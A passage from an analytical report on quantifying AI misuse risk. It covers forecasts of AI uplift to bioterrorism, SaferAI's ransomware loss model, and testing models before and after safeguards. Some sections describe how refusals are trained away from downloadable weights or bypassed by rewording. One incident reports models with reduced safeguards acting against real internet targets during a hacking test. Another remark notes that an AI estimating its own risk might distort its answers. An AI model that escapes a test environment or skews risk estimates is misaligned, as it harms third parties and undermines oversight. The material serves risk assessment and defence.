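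The results are for a world without extra safeguards. Eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments), gave their own estimates. The brackets contain 90% ranges:

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: people able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
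| Righetti: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti: expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Reviewers: expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 52,000 deaths a year.

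The reviewers' medians are close to his, but the reviewers had read his estimates and reasons in a draft before they answered, which probably pulled their answers toward his. They still disagreed a good deal, and on some questions two reviewers' ranges did not overlap. With AI, the six experts' median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The two increases can differ this much because each median comes from a separate question, and a different expert can be in the middle each time.

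Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year at about $100 billion, using a US government figure for the value of a life, and concludes that the AI would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition doesn't include a probability, so an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people counts as severe whether its yearly chance is 0.15% or 1%. The comparison works only if OpenAI meant average harm per year, which it didn't say.

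### Why the central values don't give the published deaths

Righetti's yearly chances of 0.15% without AI and 1.0% with it can be approximately reproduced. But multiplying the recalculated chances by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,000 deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with it, twice what he published.

The difference arises because he ran the calculation 100,000 times with values drawn from the ranges, rather than multiplying the central values. NUREG-1150, the nuclear study, also ran its calculation many times in this way. His published figure is the median, the middle result. His range for the deaths in an epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million and is very lopsided. If three epidemics killed 100,000, 1 million and 10 million people, the median would be 1 million deaths, but the average would be 3.7 million because the largest epidemic dominates it.

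For the kind of distribution Righetti used, a range from 100,000 to 10 million has a median of 1 million and an average of about 2.7 million. His figure of 2.5 million is close to that average, but the median of the simulations depends mainly on the range's median. Multiplying by 1 million instead of 2.5 million gives about 1,600 deaths a year without AI and 11,000 with it, much closer to his figures of 2,000 and 14,000.

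Adding the groups' medians also doesn't give the overall median. Without AI, the median chance of an attack in a given year is 0.35% for the PhDs, 0.1% for the graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. These add up to 0.5%, but Righetti's median for all three groups together is about 1%, because in many of the simulations at least one group's chance is unusually high.

Righetti's figures are medians, but "expected deaths" normally means an average over everything that might be true, including the worst cases. If his results are about as skewed as his inputs, the averages are roughly four times higher, at about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it. A government comparing this risk with others should use averages for all of them.

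### Putting the trial into the model

Righetti's threshold is a gain of 10 percentage points. The raw counts from Active Site's trial make a gain of more than about 7 points unlikely, and the full procedure Righetti has in mind is harder than the trial's separate tasks. His three-month period is longer than the trial's eight weeks, but the trial is still fair evidence that mid-2025 models, when used by beginners, were below the threshold.

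The model can also use the trial's best estimate, that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.32. If this multiplier applies only to the graduates, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.17%. At the top of the trial's range, 2.35, it rises to 0.20%, which is still only about a quarter higher than the risk without AI.

AI's effect on the PhDs is more uncertain because the trial didn't include any. If AI improved their success by the same factor of 1.32, the yearly chance would also rise to about 0.20%, nearly four times the increase from the same improvement among the graduates. AI may help experts more than beginners, because experts can spot its mistakes, or less, because they need less help.

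The trial's length matters too, because an eight-week trial measures how much AI helps people at the start but gives little evidence about those who keep going. Righetti estimates that of the attackers who put in a month of work, about a third would carry on for three months and 8% for a year. Experts in a survey he drew on gave a graduate a 0.8% chance of making the virus after three months but 7% after a year, so most of the successes would come from the few who persist.

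### What forecasters expected

That survey came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, from July 2025, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. This covers laboratory accidents and states as well as lone attackers, but it leaves out smaller epidemics, so the answers aren't directly comparable with Righetti's. A summary by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians for 2028:

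| What the experts were to assume | Yearly chance of such an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and checks on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. The experts gave a slightly lower risk to a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza than to one in which a model does well on a written test, though the first sounds far more dangerous. They may have taken the test result as a sign that AI in 2028 would be powerful in other ways too. Or they may have had no clear idea how either result would change the risk and just picked a number a few times higher than 0.3%.

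Experts linked a fivefold rise in risk to AI passing the written test, which most of them thought wouldn't happen until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio and found that o3 had already passed. A few months later, Active Site's trial gave one group of beginners access to models including o3. That group completed the core tasks no more often than the other group, so access to a model that had passed the test did not measurably help them.

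On the experts' figures, safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. This estimate is for a package in which developers keep their most capable models from being downloaded and protect them against users who try to talk them out of refusing, and the major economies make DNA suppliers check customers and orders. The estimated risk with safeguards, 0.4%, does not show how much each measure contributes. It also depends on all of them being in place, which is no longer a safe assumption when capable models are free to download.

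### How the forecasters reacted to the trial

The institute ran a second survey around Active Site's trial, which Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many participants would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI |
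|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their predictions were the least accurate. The groups were small, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere, but knowing how to do a laboratory task evidently doesn't make it easy to predict how well a beginner will do it.

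The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had best predicted the trial's results, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

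That is a small change for people who had expected AI to more than double the success rate. They would react more strongly to bad news. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast for 2028 rose to 0.7%. This asymmetry is reasonable, because a weak result in 2025 doesn't show that models will still be weak in 2028, but if models are already very helpful in 2026, later ones are unlikely to be less helpful.

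In this imagined repeat, AI makes novices five times as successful, and the forecasters' risk estimate roughly doubles. Righetti's model gives nearly the same relative increase. If AI multiplies the graduates' success by five and changes nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.28%. The close match is partly luck, because the forecasters considered a wider set of causes, but both estimates rise less than fivefold because novices account for only part of the risk.

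The forecasters predicted that if the trial were actually repeated, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those predictions look low compared with what Rodriguez and colleagues found about the 2026 models, and forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on biology tests before.

### The case against such numbers

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research then available and found it immature and often speculative. It argues that anyone who claims AI raises biological risk needs both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. Active Site's trial has since provided part of such a test, but no comparable evidence exists for R, the share of people who would try.

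We can't settle the matter within any useful time by waiting to see whether an epidemic happens, either. If the true chance of an epidemic is 1% a year, the world has an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without one. If it is 0.15% a year, that chance is 97%, so 20 years without an epidemic would do little to help us decide between the two estimates.

The estimates are also not independent of one another, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they were. Righetti used the institute's first survey to set some of his inputs. The institute recommended the five superforecasters who reviewed his model, because of their answers to that survey, and all of his reviewers saw his numbers first.

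The second survey gives a more serious reason to doubt expert forecasts. Active Site's trial is one of the few cases in this field where anyone could check them, and the median forecast for the AI group was five times too high. There is little reason to expect the same experts to do better on questions that nobody can check. More structured questioning can expose poor reasoning, but it can't make up for the fact that no expert has relevant experience.

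Righetti accepts most of this. He calls his estimates subjective and some of the uncertainty irreducible, and he published a calculator so that readers can put in their own numbers. He replies that governments and companies have to decide about safeguards anyway. An official who calls the risk "low" without giving a number has still assumed something about how many people would try and how many would succeed, but nobody else can see or challenge that assumption.

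This is a good reason to build the model, but not to rely on its totals. As with reactors, comparisons between scenarios are more reliable. E and D affect both scenarios equally, so the AI multiplies the risk by about seven whatever their true values are. But the multiplier does depend on R. Righetti puts the PhDs' rate at 0.3 attempts per million a year, with a range from 0.03 to 3. At the bottom of that range, the AI multiplies the total risk by about 17, because PhDs contribute little to begin with and the AI helps the graduates most. At the top, the multiplier is less than three.

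So the factor of seven depends heavily on how often trained biologists turn to terrorism, which no test of an AI model can measure. Righetti notes that governments may hold private information about such cases. A company could still learn something useful by running the next laboratory trial with biologists instead of beginners.

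## Cyberattacks: from benchmark scores to expected losses

Cybercrime should be easier to model than bioterrorism, since criminals attack companies every day and police forces and security firms count at least some of the results. In December 2025 SaferAI, the nonprofit that compared five safety-critical industries, published a method for turning test scores into expected losses and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

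Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a form of attack.
2. Break each scenario into parameters: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, the chance of getting through each step, and the damage if the attack succeeds.
3. Estimate every parameter for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
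4. For each parameter, pick a test of AI ability that can stand in for the help an attacker would get.
5. Ask experts how the parameter would change if an AI could do the test's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a yearly loss with a range.

Once the experts have answered, anyone can enter a new model's test results and get a new estimate without asking them again. The companies' capability thresholds include no similar way to turn test results into an estimate.

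The nine scenarios appear in a companion report by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They range from amateurs who redirect a company's invoices to a state that steals weapons designs. The scenarios in between are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that knock a website offline, ransomware against medium-sized and large firms, and sabotage of small and large power utilities.

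### One scenario in numbers

The report works through the ransomware attack on medium-sized firms in most detail. A criminal group of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands money. The expected loss is

groups × attempts per group per year × chance of success × damage per success.

To estimate the number of groups, SaferAI started with about 700 criminal outfits that rent ransomware from larger operators. It assumed that 200 of them were ten-person groups, that 40% of these groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through unpatched software. That leaves about ten groups, with a range of 1 to 40.

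The number of attempts is harder to estimate, because criminals don't report failed attacks. SaferAI estimated 150 attempts a year from the hours such a group could work, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay together. It settled on 200. The estimate of 350 assumes that 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished model has a success rate of 6.4%, which would give about 550 attempts from the same records.

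An attempt has to get through nine uncertain steps. Their probabilities multiply to 6.4%, so the ten groups succeed about 128 times a year. Each success costs the victim $650,000 in recovery, and there is a 30% chance that the victim also pays a ransom of $550,000. SaferAI rounds the expected damage per success to $0.8 million and estimates a loss of $102 million a year without AI.

The next table shows how the most likely values change with AI. The middle column is for the best models of October 2025, and the last column is for an AI that can do the hardest tasks in both tests SaferAI used. The figures with AI come from simulated experts. The last two rows are calculated by multiplication, and SaferAI published those results only for the baseline.

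| | No AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running their own code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other steps together | 59% | 59% | 59% |
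| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| **Chance of success** | **6.4%** | **about 10%** | **about 13%** |
| **Loss per year** | **$102 million** | **about $240 million** | **about $560 million** |

In the middle column, the loss more than doubles because small increases in four parameters multiply. The chance of success rises by a factor of 1.6, the number of groups by 1.2, and attempts and damage by about 1.1 each. SaferAI measures each parameter's share of the rise by comparing the logarithms of these increases. On that measure, the chance of success accounts for a little over half of the rise in this example.

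Murray and colleagues found that the most important parameter varied across the nine scenarios but was never the number of attempts. The simulated experts predicted that more frequent attacks would strain a group's infrastructure and draw police attention.

All these figures assume that criminals have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders change nothing. If safeguards kept half of the groups from getting any help from the AI, the middle column's loss would fall to about $170 million. Safeguards couldn't bring it below $102 million, because the groups were attacking firms before they had AI.

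SaferAI's own totals come from 100,000 simulated draws. With the AI of October 2025, the most likely loss is $103 million a year, with a range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With the stronger AI, it is $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

The $103 million estimate and the $102 million baseline were calculated differently, so their closeness does not show that AI made almost no difference. The baseline is a product of most likely values, while the $103 million is the most likely result of a simulation. When many uncertain probabilities are multiplied, one low value is enough to make the product low, so the most common simulated result is far below the product of the most likely values. For the chance of success with current AI, the most common simulated result is 1.6%, while multiplying the most likely values gives about 10%. Righetti's medians and averages differed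 for a similar reason.

### Asking experts twice

This was the only scenario for which SaferAI asked human experts to estimate the effect of AI. It used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates alone, see and discuss one another's reasons, and then estimate again. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten parameters at five levels of AI ability. For each of the 50 combinations, they had to give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

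The experts often discussed factors that no test of hacking skill measures. On the number of groups, some argued that the main barrier to entering the ransomware business is being accepted by an operator. LockBit, a large operator, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI could let a group make more attempts by taking over the slowest technical work, but the group might not want to attract more attention. The experts disagreed especially strongly about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom.

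There were only nine experts, and some of their answers look careless. One expert estimated a parameter with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Those whose estimates were far from the group's average ought to have given wide ranges. Some did, but for others the width of the range was almost unrelated to the distance from the average.

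### Simulated experts

A study like this takes weeks or months for a single scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a network defender and a malware analyst. One human specialist then reviewed the results for implausible values.

For the ransomware scenario, which has both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences also multiply, and the humans predicted an increase in losses that was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. The humans also became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, which makes sense for systems that nobody has seen, but the simulated experts did not.

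The table above therefore shows the lower estimates. The human estimates aren't necessarily right, though, since biosecurity experts and forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI in Active Site's trial.

The simulated estimates have a further fault that affects comparisons between scenarios. In two of the nine, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, current AI appears to lower the expected loss. The simulated experts did argue that clumsy AI tools might get in a skilled attacker's way. But Murray and colleagues also trace the fall to ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. SaferAI calculates the average of a quantity as

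(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

For a most likely value of 10 and limits of 1 and 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but gives limits of 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. This lowers the expected loss by about a quarter, without any claim that AI makes attackers less effective.

SaferAI checked parts of the process. It sent one reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that an expert will catch a gross error, but a wrong value that looks plausible could still get through. The simulated experts also gave similar answers when SaferAI swapped one test for the other, which shows consistency rather than accuracy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* raises the concern that the method is circular, because the estimates of how dangerous AI is come from the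 same kind of system that is being assessed. A more capable system might also have an incentive to distort its estimates.

### Whether the tests fit the parameters

The method calls for tests that the best models still mostly fail, that researchers take seriously, and whose tasks resemble the step in question. SaferAI looked at two dozen cybersecurity tests and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

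BountyBench suits the step of gaining access, because its tasks involve exploiting exposed software. Other pairings are much looser. SaferAI linked the chance that a victim pays to Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some indication of how good the attacker's encryption would be. It admits that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark.

Invoice fraud is the clearest mismatch. It depends on convincing emails, which neither test covers, yet it showed the largest increase from current AI of all nine scenarios. The simulated experts justified this by citing AI's skill at writing personalised messages. That may well be correct, but it came from outside the tests, and the test score contributed almost nothing to the estimate.

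Even where a test fits, converting a score into a level of ability is rough. Experts answered questions about an AI that can do every task up to a certain difficulty, but real models fail some easy tasks and solve harder ones. In the best BountyBench result SaferAI had, an agent solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added up these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so it treated the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved only two of those 14, and three much harder ones. The final range of losses doesn't include any uncertainty from this step.

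Both tests also stop distinguishing between AIs once models can do the hardest task. From then on, the risk model produces the same result for every later AI, however capable. In the ransomware scenario, that result is the last column of the table, which then becomes a minimum rather than an estimate. The top Cybench score that SaferAI cites rose from about 20% for models of early 2025 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. The biology tests had already run into the same problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* welcomes a move toward more realistic tests, such as the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses.

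Harder tests solve only part of the problem, because someone has to ask the experts again about every parameter linked to a new test. Murray and colleagues estimate that this takes up to a month of part-time work per scenario by people who know both AI and cybersecurity. The method therefore saves effort only while its tests remain useful, and in 2025 tests did not remain useful for long.

### When the parameters depend on one another

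As in a reactor's event tree, the chance of each step has to take account of the steps before it. Attackers who have got through those steps are better than average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all groups are strong and pass any step 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and pass 30% of the time. The strong groups get through five steps 59% of the time and the weak groups almost never do, so the overall success rate is about 30%. Using the average pass rate of 60% for each of the five steps would give only 8%.

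SaferAI deals with this by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. That is enough in principle, but an expert has to imagine how the mix of attackers changes from step to step, and the baseline figures come partly from general statistics about firms' defences that are not adjusted for this change.

AI is another source of dependence between the steps, because a model that is good at one step is probably good at the others. If experts have underestimated the model at one step, they have probably underestimated it at all of them, so a simulation that draws each value separately underestimates the probability of extreme outcomes. SaferAI partly corrects for this by taking all the values in a draw from the same expert, so that it doesn't mix an optimist's estimates with a pessimist's.

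The method also ignores how the main parameters affect one another, which can change the estimated benefit of a defence. If better patching halves the chance of getting in, losses in the model fall by half. But in its working figures, SaferAI assumes that half of all attempts fail after one day of effort, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed, for an average of 4.25 days. If patching turns half of the longer attempts into one-day failures, the average drops to about 2.6 days, and the group has time for 1.6 times as many attempts. SaferAI sees no shortage of vulnerable firms to try next, so losses would fall by about a fifth instead of a half.

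Modelling every such link isn't practical either. Five parameters have 10 possible pairs and ten have 45, and the estimate for each link may be as uncertain as the parameters themselves. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives this as a reason to keep models small. A reasonable compromise would be to add only the links that could change a decision, such as the one between failed attempts and new attempts.

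### Setting thresholds with Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2026 that starts with the dependencies. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. SaferAI already uses a simple one for its calculations. Jackson's group wants a fuller network that includes defences as well as attacks, and wants to use it to answer a different question, how likely it is that AI-enabled cyber risk has crossed a limit at which a regulator or company should act.

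A network can revise its answer as evidence comes in. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the limit has been crossed. Testers then use an AI to break into a practice network, which they would manage 80% of the time if the limit had been crossed and 20% of the time if it had not. The chance that it has been crossed rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%.

One drawback is that someone has to supply many probabilities. An item with ten yes-or-no causes needs one for each of their 1,024 combinations. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

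*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which came out of a workshop where 22 experts discussed both approaches, treats them as complementary. Members of both teams helped write it, so it was unlikely to favour either, but its reasoning is sound. Someone deciding which defence to pay for needs to know the individual steps of an attack, while someone deciding whether to halt a release needs a reliable answer about whether the risk exceeds one limit. The workshop's participants also noted that a set of scenarios covers only part of the danger, so its total is closer to a lower bound. This matters little when comparing defences, but a regulator who checked the total against a limit could approve a system whose risk exceeds it.

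Participants favoured running several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. If the models give different estimates of the yearly loss but all rank the same defence first, a company can act on the ranking. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence if their numbers all come from the same few experts or the same AI.

### Checking the model against real crime

SaferAI made one comparison between its baseline and recorded crime. In the baseline, the ten groups collect about $21 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as these groups' members, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The research firm Chainalysis counted $813 million for 2024. This is a useful check on the baseline, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage, and the comparison does not test any estimates about AI.

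Murray and colleagues suggest checking estimates of AI's effect against yearly damage totals. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and consistent records show no change, its estimates need review. The ransomware table implies an increase closer to a doubling, which would be harder to detect than a tenfold one because the records vary by more than that even without AI. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom rose by a factor of 2.6 in one year, and the next year's survey reported a fall of half.

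Records also rarely show whether an attacker used AI, and they omit most failed attacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that it will soon be impossible to observe crime committed without AI, because criminals are building it into their ordinary work. A rise in losses could then come from AI, weaker policing or a new way of laundering money, and the totals alone wouldn't show which.

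The workshop's participants therefore suggested testing parts of a model with uplift trials, which can check large effects. According to the table, an AI able to do the hardest tasks would raise the chance of getting in from 60% to 77%, and a trial with about 110 attempts in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. For the AI of October 2025, the predicted rise is from 60% to 66%, and a trial would need about 1,000 attempts in each group to have the same chance of detecting it. The people making the attempts would also have to be as skilled as a professional ransomware gang, since a trial with novices would test a different parameter.

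## Dangerous ability and safeguards: testing models before and after mitigation

The bioterrorism and ransomware estimates assumed that attackers could use AI without safeguards. Most people use products that have safeguards, so a risk claim about a product also needs evidence of how much of the model's ability an attacker can use despite them. Researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, compared four models from 2024 to show why this requires testing models both before and after safeguards are added.

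In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) first asked each model questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, worded mildly enough not to set off safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
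| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | About 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | Below 15% |

Both columns are needed to compare the models, because o1 resembles GPT-4o in the first but complied less than a third as often, and resembles Gemini in the second but had far more chemistry knowledge. If someone got past the refusals or stole the model, o1 would be more useful to them than Gemini. o1's safety therefore depended more on its refusals and its developer's security than Gemini's did.

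Bowen and colleagues set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. By those thresholds, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, while o1 appeared safe to offer through OpenAI's own servers as long as nobody stole its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The other two models might be safe even with broader access. The researchers called both thresholds arbitrary, and changing them can change the conclusions. With a knowledge threshold of 50%, Claude would have been classed with o1. A 15% compliance rate is also not obviously low, since an attacker can reword a request and try again.

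The researchers also had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the released models instead. They could not train the models further or check whether safety training had lowered their scores. The first column is therefore best read as a lower bound, which matters most for Claude because it was only five points below the line. The comparison demonstrates the method well but doesn't establish that any of the four models was safe.

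Few companies at the time published test results from both before and after mitigation. OpenAI did for o1. Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, while Google reported on Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Alibaba published basic tests of the finished Qwen-2.5, Meta wrote one sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests of R1.

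### OpenAI's paired scores

OpenAI built its first safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, around rating each model before and after mitigation. The trial version, published in December 2023, covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In each area, both ratings would be low, medium, high or critical.

OpenAI used the two ratings for different decisions. It could release a model only if every rating after mitigation was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if every such rating was high or lower. A high rating before mitigation required OpenAI to tighten security, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters and train it to stop refusing.

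The rating after mitigation was harder to interpret. Testers can put the same questions to the finished product, but if it refuses them, it scores close to zero. This shows that the safeguards are on and that they block openly dangerous questions. But a drop from 70% to 5%, for example, doesn't show whether a determined attacker would need ten minutes or a year to get around them.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the paired ratings with two separate reports. A capabilities report determines whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" ability, and adding safeguards no longer lowers that rating. If the model reaches either level, a safeguards report has to describe the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the remaining risk. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. An internal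 safety group reviews the reports and advises the company's leaders.

This resembles the method used in chemical plants, where the danger without safeguards determines how reliable the safeguards have to be. But OpenAI requires only that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It sets no maximum failure rate, so a reader can't tell whether a safeguard that stops nine attackers in ten would pass.

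In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, became the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, without proof that the model could help a novice make a weapon. The safety claim then rested almost entirely on the second report, as it has for later models rated High, such as GPT-5.5.

### What "before mitigation" can mean

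A developer can remove some safeguards and leave others, and the test result depends on which ones are removed. Suppose the developer runs two more tests on the virology model that scored 70% in its helpful-only version and 5% as a finished product (the scores are invented).

| Version tested | Score | Who could get this much help |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | 5% | A user who asks directly |
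| Filters off, refusal training left in | 30% | Someone whose access bypasses the filters |
| Helpful-only | 70% | Someone who also gets past the refusals |
| Helpful-only, then trained further on virology | 80% | Someone with the weights, suitable data and the skill to train a model |

If the company's capability threshold is 75%, only the last version reaches it. A company that tested the second version could report a score of 30% and truthfully say it tested without filters, but that score would greatly understate the model's capability.

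Anthropic's current models show how much the first two rows can differ in practice. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners. A statement about the risk from "the model" would be ambiguous because the two products give different people different amounts of help.

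A helpful-only version can also understate a model's ability. After the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, it hasn't yet learned to refuse requests or to answer questions well. OpenAI's 2023 framework dealt with this by requiring tests of both these raw models, with carefully written prompts, and versions trained for the particular misuse. Testing without tools can also understate ability. In the tests of o3 on laboratory protocols, only a version with web browsing and no refusals beat the median expert.

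Which version of a model to test depends on the claim. To argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer should test the strongest version the developer can make. To estimate the risk from a product as people use it now, the developer needs to work out who can get each version and how many people that is.

Testing without safeguards carries its own risk. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately allowed. In ten of those runs, ai.rud.is reports, the models acted against real targets on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, incidents in outside testers' environments led the company to ask every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.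 These tests evidently need other safeguards, such as a network with no route to real computers.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the last row of the table matters most, because the developer's filters and monitoring don't run on other people's computers, users can train away the refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI had to assess these risks before it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. They were its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2 in 2019.

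*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker with plenty of computing power, experience in training models, and the means to collect suitable data. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it with a web browser on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cyberattacks, they trained it on hacking-competition exercises that it could attempt by writing and running code.

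The resulting model still did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. In biology it did slightly better than the open models already available, but on most tests at least one of them scored nearly as well without any special training. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High and that releasing it would not add much to what attackers could already download.

This is much better evidence than a refusal test because it addresses what a capable attacker would do with the weights. But the conclusion depends on two comparisons, and each has a weakness. o3 was close to High in biology, so a model that scores below o3 may be only slightly below the High threshold, and nobody outside the company knows where that threshold is.

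The comparison with other open models instead measures how much the release adds to existing danger. This matters because withholding a model achieves little if an equally good one is free to download. But the comparison doesn't establish that the existing danger is acceptable, and small increases from successive releases can add up here too.

The "worst case" was also only the worst that one team could produce in 2025. Other people can apply better training methods and tools to the same weights for years. A company that hosts its model can respond by changing the filters or withdrawing the model, so it can accept a narrower safety margin than a company that publishes the weights.

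OpenAI filtered some hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data, and this kind of safeguard remains in place after the model is published because users can't simply switch the missing knowledge back on. They can still supply it through further training or by letting the model search the web, but the researchers tried both, so their result is a fairer measure of the safeguard than a quiz without a browser would have been.

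### From a safeguard test to a share of harm prevented

A company that doesn't release its model's weights can count its filters and monitoring as reductions in risk, but it has to say how large the reductions are. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to do this. A hypothetical developer hires testers to try to get harmful help from the protected model and measures how much effort they need. It uses that measurement in a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how many would give up and how much the others would gain. It then compares the resulting risk with a limit, and repeats the estimate while the product is in use.

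A much simpler calculation uses the earlier example of 50 would-be attackers a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success that the AI's help doubles. Without safeguards, the AI adds

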